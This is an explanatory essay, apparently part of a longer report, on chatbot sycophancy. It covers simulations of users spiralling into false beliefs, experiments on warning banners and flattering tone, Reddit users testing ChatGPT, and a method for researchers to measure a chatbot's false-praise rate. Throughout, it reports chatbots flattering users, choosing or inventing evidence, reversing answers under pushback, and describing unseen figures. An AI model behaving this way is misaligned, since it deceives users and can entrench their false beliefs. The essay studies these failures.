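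Informed users spiralled much less often than naive users at every sycophancy rate. But at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, they still spiralled significantly more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, their risk of spiralling declined because the chatbot agreed so consistently that they noticed its sycophancy.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that could report only true evidence but chose which piece to report. Naive users were safer with this chatbot than with one that invented evidence, but informed users were less safe, perhaps because selection is harder to detect than invention. A chatbot that praises an idea by listing only its real strengths may be similarly hard to detect.

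Awareness still helps, because the remaining risk is small. Someone who starts at even odds, has a correct model of her source and updates correctly has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of something false. For the informed user, this limit applies to the average over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible, so her risk can be somewhat higher at particular rates. A naive user's risk can reach 50%. Chandra and colleagues stress that even a slight risk matters for a product with a vast number of users, quoting OpenAI's Sam Altman that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

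The simulation therefore doesn't explain why the banners hardly changed participants' views. An ideal user who believed the warning would have heavily discounted the chatbot's agreement, so most participants either did not apply the warning to their own conversation or did not reason as the model assumes.

Chandra and colleagues mention two men who developed delusional beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to think he was living in a false universe, and Allan Brooks thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both eventually suspected their chatbot of sycophancy but kept believing what it told them. These two cases don't show how common this is. A user in the simulation keeps her suspicion in mind every time she reads a reply, whereas a person might suspect the chatbot and later forget.

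### When the reply itself sounds insincere

A warning banner appears before people have seen anything suspicious, but a gushing reply can itself make them suspicious while they are deciding whether to believe it.

Sun and Wang (2026) studied this in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, using the experiment on self-driving cars that the University of Florida described. The 224 participants rated how authentic their chatbot seemed, including whether it was pretending to please its users, so the rating comes close to measuring whether people suspected a motive to flatter.

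| Average authenticity (1–7) | Moved towards the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Without compliments | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic only when it came without compliments. In written comments, 26 participants whose chatbot agreed with and complimented them said it was too agreeable, and one compared it to a "yes man". A participant whose chatbot agreed without compliments wrote that he didn't think it was programmed to agree, because "I was making good points".

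The pattern needs confirmation because the statistical evidence for an interaction between agreement and compliments was only moderate (p = 0.033), and participants barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81.

The experiment also provides stronger evidence about trust than about influence. Participants' attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly overall. Sun and Wang report that the chatbot that agreed without compliments reinforced people's opinions most often, at a rate of 72.9%, compared with 57.1% for the one that presented both sides without compliments. But they counted an opinion as reinforced if it had stayed the same, so the figures do not show that agreement strengthened anyone's views.

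If the pattern holds, making a chatbot less gushing could make its remaining sycophancy more persuasive. Users who have learned to distrust "What a brilliant idea!" may take a sober tone as a sign of independent judgment. A chatbot that calmly says "the approach is sound, and the second experiment is the right one to run first" might be flattering them just as much. Yuan Sun calls this quieter influence "much harder to detect" in the University of Florida's account.

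Users can notice that a chatbot is insincere and still respond to its warmth. In *When Flattery Backfires* (Sun, Liao and Yang, 2026), 167 people got product recommendations from a brand's AI agent. They found a flattering agent warmer but less authentic, and both impressions were linked to what they thought of the brand and whether they intended to buy. This was true for both luxury and mass-market brands.

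Outside the laboratory, some users check whether their chatbots are sycophantic. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Many users spotted sycophancy from stock words of praise such as "Beautiful" and "Perfect". Others tested for it. One user suggested weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Some put the same request to other chatbots, and others noticed that ChatGPT changed its position when they rephrased a question.

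These tests give users something the banners didn't, which is evidence about their own chatbot's false-praise rate.

But some people who detected sycophancy did not distrust it. Noshin and colleagues used keyword lists to estimate that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9% expressed negative ones. Some users valued the affirmation during a mental health crisis or a period of loneliness. The estimates are rough and come from people who chose to discuss the subject, so they can't show how many users notice sycophancy.

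Noticing sycophancy can also be upsetting. ChatGPT's encouragement had convinced one user that a project would succeed, and the user gave up on it after learning that the chatbot tended to please people. By the formula, that may have been an overcorrection, because learning that praise was uninformative should return someone to what she believed before she heard it, not convince her that the idea is bad.

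Another user had learned to skip the compliments and read only the rest of the reply. This avoids the most recognisable flattery, but the assistant may still agree too readily in the rest or leave out weaknesses in the user's idea.

### Labels in proposed laws

Legislators have considered warning labels, especially to protect minors. Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's bill SB 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's bill S9051B, on AI companion features considered unsafe for minors. They say recent proposals on the social use of AI focus on disclosing that a chatbot is AI.

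In their experiment, that disclosure had no detectable effect on trust or influence. Participants may already have known what it told them. The disclosure could matter more to someone who believes an online companion is a person, although in the earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who thought approval came from an AI trusted it less but were influenced about as much.

An explicit sycophancy warning is more likely to be useful, because people who saw one said they were less likely to return to the chatbot. If they acted on that, they would have fewer sycophantic conversations, even if each one influenced them as much as before. The experiment measured only intentions, and only in adults, so it can't show how the teenagers the bills are meant to protect would respond.

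## Researchers who ask a chatbot about their own ideas

A researcher can try out a new idea on a friend or a chatbot, and either may encourage her more than the idea deserves. The two differ in ways that seem to justify giving the chatbot's opinion more weight, but only some of these differences do.

### A friend's encouragement and a chatbot's

A researcher can easily see that a friend wants to be kind, and she can allow for it. She can't see a chatbot's bias toward pleasing her, because it comes from training. This makes the chatbot's praise look more reliable than the friend's, though it isn't. If anything, the friend's praise is more useful to her because she can correct for its bias.

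A friend who tells a researcher that her idea won't work also risks hurting her or sounding jealous. A chatbot faces no such social risk, but that doesn't make it more candid if its training favoured praise.

A chatbot's criticism is also easy to reverse. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a paper on relationship advice, cites research in which follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" made language models change their answers 46% of the time and lowered their performance by 17%. A friend who has gone through the awkwardness of telling a researcher that her control group is wrong will probably not take it back because she looks doubtful. The researcher can, however, ask a chatbot for objections ten times in a row without wearing anyone out.

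A chatbot seems to know more than most friends, which is a good reason to trust it on some questions. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, all 22,977 papers in full review received a labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a voluntary survey in which authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones for identifying technical errors. But the most common complaint in their written comments was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. A researcher should therefore take "equation 4 contradicts equation 2" more seriously than "this is an important contribution" when a chatbot reviews their work.

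Chatbots give more detailed reasons than friends do. Detail is useful if the researcher can check it, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot examined the work. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two openly available models review conference papers, sometimes without the figures. Half of the reviews written without the figures described them anyway.

Privacy is an advantage of asking a chatbot. A researcher can show it an idea that she would be embarrassed to show a colleague, and may find a flaw months earlier as a result. But this privacy gives her no reason to believe the chatbot's reply.

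Finally, a friend who calls an idea brilliant may have to explain himself if it fails, because the researcher will remember what he said. A chatbot doesn't face that consequence. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) surveyed 51 conference reviewers who had received AI feedback and found that they still saw themselves as accountable for their reviews. A researcher who follows a chatbot's advice is also accountable for the result, since she loses the year if the idea fails. This is a reason to trust the friend slightly more, though friends rarely suffer much for a mistaken compliment either.

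### Comfort after five days of advice

People can come to prefer asking a chatbot without deciding that it is a better judge. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had survey information about the participant, and the control group's had neither.

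At the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend (d = 0.62), a subject-matter expert (0.66) or an acquaintance (1.26). These figures adjust for how comfortable people were before the first conversation. The gap between the chatbot and an expert was about 0.3 smaller for people whose chatbot had the survey information.

Akbulut and colleagues report that participants in the other two groups became less comfortable asking people for advice. However, everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it's hard to know how much of the change came from the chatbot and how much from other causes, such as spending five days thinking about difficult relationships. The result also seems to conflict with the three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in which participants still preferred close friends and family for personal advice. But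 that experiment measured whom people were inclined to consult, and someone who finds it easier to ask a chatbot may still choose to ask her sister.

A person may also be comfortable asking a chatbot because nobody will think less of her, yet not give much weight to its answer. Two other measures in the study come closer to measuring belief. With each further conversation, participants rated the chatbot as more competent (by about 0.15 standard deviations) and reported being more receptive to its advice (by about 0.08). They probably had little chance in five days to find out whether the advice was good, so the rise in perceived competence may be due more to familiarity than to evidence.

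If researchers react in the same way, the main effect may be on when they show their ideas to colleagues. Someone who gets used to taking her ideas to a chatbot may show them to a sceptical colleague only after she has put work into them, or not at all.

### How scientists use and rate AI feedback

No published experiment seems to have tested whether researchers respond differently to praise for their ideas when it comes from a chatbot rather than a friend. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticized research on sycophancy for not evaluating human perception. The experiments that do evaluate it have mostly recruited members of the public.

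Applying these results to researchers is extrapolation because the evidence comes from other settings. For example, the evidence on labelling approval as AI-written comes from imagined quarrels, the evidence on warning banners from real disputes, the evidence on perceived bias from political conversations, and the evidence on confirming examples from a number puzzle.

The earlier results for educated people and experienced forecasters suggest that researchers may be harder to flatter than most people. But if scientists share the bias blind spot, confidence in their own objectivity could make it worse. A researcher who is sure she judges her work impartially has little reason to suspect that she believes a compliment because she likes it.

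Scientists are wary of AI in general. According to Futurism, surveys by the publisher Wiley found that the share of researchers worried about AI making things up rose from 51% in 2024 to 64% in 2025, while the share using AI rose from 45% to 62%. The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds* reports that 59% of researchers thought humans were better than AI at giving feedback and reviewing papers. These surveys measured trust, and the Wiley figures show that use of a tool can rise along with worry about it.

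Smaller studies show how researchers handle these doubts. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 15 researchers described what they were doing as they worked. Ten used AI only for low-stakes tasks, and seven lost confidence in it because its ideas or summaries were too generic. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), people who tried an AI system for literature reviews rated it lowest on whether they would trust its output without a human check.

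Researchers sometimes take important questions to AI instead of to people. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, includes a questionnaire stating that researchers often took "epistemological tasks" to the AI and went to their human co-authors about presentation and structure. Epistemological tasks presumably include working out what the evidence supports, where a sycophantic answer would do the most damage.

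Researchers tend to like AI feedback on their own papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which 57.4% of 308 researchers found feedback from GPT-4 helpful or very helpful. In the larger AAAI-26 survey, which had 5,834 responses, AI reviews scored higher than human ones by 0.67 points for identifying technical errors and 0.61 for raising points that people had not considered, on a scale from −2 to 2. They did worse on three of the nine criteria, one of which was overemphasising minor issues. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and committee members did.

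The survey also has the most direct evidence that scientists see AI feedback as objective. In 320 written comments, one of the five most common kinds of praise was that the AI reviews were more objective and consistent than human ones. This fits the first step of the perceived-neutrality explanation. But the AI reviews were mostly useful for their criticism, and nobody tested whether authors believed the favourable parts more because an AI had written them.

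Authors may also have found the AI fair because its reviews contained no score or recommendation, so none of them recommended rejecting a paper. If people judge a source's fairness partly by its verdict, the lack of one could by itself have made the AI seem fairer. Respondents also chose to take part, so AI enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

Experts often keep their own judgment after reading AI feedback. Only 13.8% of the AAAI-26 reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites a study at ICLR, another large AI conference, in which 27% of reviewers revised their assessments after optional AI feedback.

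The AAAI-26 figure depends on people noticing and admitting that the AI influenced them, so the true figure could be higher. Both figures also come from experts judging other people's papers. Someone judging her own idea wants a particular answer, and she usually has no human reviews to compare with the chatbot's.

### Measuring the false-praise rate

General warnings about sycophancy have little effect, and a researcher who relies on feeling suspicious will miss praise that sounds sober. She could instead measure how often her chatbot praises bad ideas, as follows:

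1. Collect 20 ideas that she knows are flawed, such as abandoned projects whose fatal problem is now clear.
2. Describe each one as she would have done before the problem came to light.
3. Give each description to the chatbot in a new conversation, worded the way she would ask about a new idea.
4. Count the replies that would have encouraged her to go ahead. She should decide beforehand what counts as praise, or ask a colleague to do the counting.

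Suppose the chatbot praises 15 of the 20. Its false-praise rate is then about 0.75, with a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 0.89. If she gives a new idea a 0.2 chance of being good, and the chatbot praises 95% of good ideas, a compliment should raise her belief only to 0.24 under the formula for updating on praise. Her belief would rise to 0.31 at the low end of the interval and 0.21 at the high end, so even a rough measurement shows that she shouldn't start planning the paper.

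If the chatbot had praised only three of the 20, its praise should raise her belief to about 0.61. So the check can give her reason to trust a chatbot as well as to doubt it. It is easier to do with a chatbot than with a friend, who would remember the old projects and lose interest long before the end.

The 95% figure for good ideas is an assumption, and she should test it too, with ideas that turned out well.

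Research on AI reviewers suggests that at least some models often praise weak papers. Alharbi tested two AI models on 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clear acceptances 6.8. When the models saw only the text, without the authors' names, their average scores for every group of papers were between 7.0 and 7.2, so a researcher could have learned almost nothing about her paper from a 7.

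These were older models, and other systems do better. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a publishing platform with AI reviewers, where papers that human experts had accepted received median AI scores above 4.5 and those they had rejected received about 3.0. The results differ, and neither shows how a researcher's own chatbot would respond to her ideas, so she has good reason to test it.

The models in Alharbi's study may not have been flattering anyone, since they were reviewing papers rather than talking to the authors, and the scores were the same whether the authors were given prestigious or obscure affiliations. A model might overpraise because it is bad at finding faults. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that AI reviewers trained on a literature where more than 85% of results are positive may not be able to recognize failure, though this hypothesis is untested. The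 check counts false praise whatever its cause, so the researcher doesn't need to determine whether the chatbot is sycophantic or just bad at finding faults.

### Where the check can go wrong

If a researcher tests her chatbot by giving it flawed ideas, the result depends on the kind of flaws she chooses. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 flaws in published papers and asked an AI to review each altered paper. With a single prompt, it caught 61% of flaws in correctness but only 26% of flaws in significance, such as misjudging how the work relates to earlier research. A researcher who tests her chatbot mostly on ideas with technical mistakes may conclude that it is strict, and then believe its praise for an idea that is technically sound but unimportant.

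The flaws in her old ideas may also be unusually easy to find, since somebody found them. A new idea that has survived her own scrutiny probably has subtler flaws, and if so, the false-praise rate for such ideas is higher than the one she measured.

A researcher may be wrong about which of her ideas were bad, because good ideas sometimes fail through bad luck or poor execution. Suppose a chatbot praised 15 of 20 ideas she considered bad. If four of the 20 were actually good and the chatbot praised all four, it praised 11 of the 16 bad ideas, a rate of 0.69 instead of 0.75. Published work can also be wrongly judged a failure. *FLAWS* (2025), a paper on testing whether AI can find errors in research, notes that comments on PubPeer, a website where people report problems in papers, can rest on misinterpretations.

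A second disadvantage of published failures is that the chatbot may have learned about them in training, so it could seem to have good judgment when it was only repeating what it had learned. Alharbi avoided this problem by using papers submitted after the models' training data ended. Researchers can also avoid it by using ideas they have never shared.

The rate can also change when a company updates its chatbot. An OpenAI update in April 2025, for example, made its chatbot more flattering. The rate may also rise during a long conversation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports evidence of this, so a rate measured on single messages may be too low for a chatbot that has been helping her with the idea all afternoon. She could repeat a few of the tests after an update and ask for the final verdict in a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off.

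Knowing how often a chatbot praises ideas won't help a researcher if she forgets it when the chatbot praises hers. Before asking, she could write down how likely she thinks her idea is to be good, and what that estimate should become if the chatbot praises it. If she had written 0.20 and 0.24, she would notice if she then raised her estimate to 0.45.

### Asking without giving away the answer

Chatbots are more sycophantic when a prompt reveals what the user hopes to hear, so one remedy is to hide that. In Naveed and Fain's tests, a phrase such as "I wrote" usually made a chatbot's feedback more positive. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and more so when the user wrote in the first person. It may help to ask "Does this proposal solve the problem?" instead of writing "I think my idea solves this."

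Mentioning one's qualifications probably won't help. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that the model's answers depended on whether the user stated an opinion, and that claimed expertise had a negligible effect.

Hiding which side is the user's reduces a chatbot's bias toward the user more than telling it to ignore that information. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models both sides of 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about cleaning. They changed only which side belonged to the user and kept the rest of the text the same. In a dispute where GPT-4.1 would otherwise have had no preference, the average shift was large enough to make it side with the user about 99% of the time.

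When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and, by the same calculation, would have sided with the user only about 5% of the time. The other model, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, remained strongly sycophantic. An instruction such as "be brutally honest" could similarly produce criticism that is as unrelated to the idea as the praise was.

Christian and Mazor then showed each model the answer that a copy of itself would give without knowing which side was the user's. The models usually followed the copy's answer, but did so significantly more often when it favoured the user. A researcher who gets a blind verdict in a new conversation should therefore read it herself rather than ask the original chatbot to assess it.

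Small changes in wording also affect how often chatbots agree with users. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better name raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points, with increases in 105 of the models. Sounding unsure didn't protect users, since "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" got 27 points more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?" If the same is true of questions about research ideas, a hesitant "this might be promising, maybe?" is one of the worst ways to ask.

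Asking a chatbot to compare ideas can help because it can't rank them all first. When Parikh's question named both options, agreement with the one being tested fell from 48% to 31%, partly because models more often rejected both. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accepted the same argument more often when a user raised it as an objection to the model's answer than when the model judged the argument and the answer side by side.

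The researcher could mix her new idea with four old ones that she knows are flawed and ask the chatbot which of the five is best, without saying which is new. If her idea is no better than the others, it should come first about one time in five, so the false-praise rate is 0.2 no matter how often the chatbot usually praises ideas. If a good idea would come first 60% of the time, then a win should raise her belief that her idea is good from 0.20 to 0.43. An ordinary compliment from the chatbot that praised 15 of 20 flawed ideas should raise it only to 0.24.

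That calculation assumes that the new idea differs from the other four only in quality. She should write all five at the same length and in the same style, and repeat the question with the order changed. She should also be careful if the chatbot helped her write the new one, since AI reviewers in *LLM-REVal* (2025) preferred the AI-written paper in 66% of comparisons and the human-written one in 26%. Winning shows only that her idea is probably better than four bad ones, so it's worth including a good idea or two when she has them.

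A researcher can get more useful criticism from a chatbot by asking it to look for specific problems than by asking what it thinks. Alharbi planted 145 errors in papers, and the models found 12.1% of them when simply asked to review the papers. Adding an instruction to check claims against the results, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%. The AAAI-26 system, which examined a paper in several stages and then criticised its own review, caught 64% of the flaws that Biswas and colleagues had planted, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Both methods still missed many flaws, so "no problems found" is weak evidence that there are none.

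Most of this research used disputes, factual questions or everyday choices, so a researcher can't assume a given wording will work for her ideas. She can test it by running the same 20 flawed ideas through the chatbot again with the new wording. A fall from 15 compliments to 10 could easily be chance, but a fall to 5 would be good evidence that the new wording reduces false praise. She would then need to try the same wording on her good ideas, in case the chatbot had become harsher about everything.
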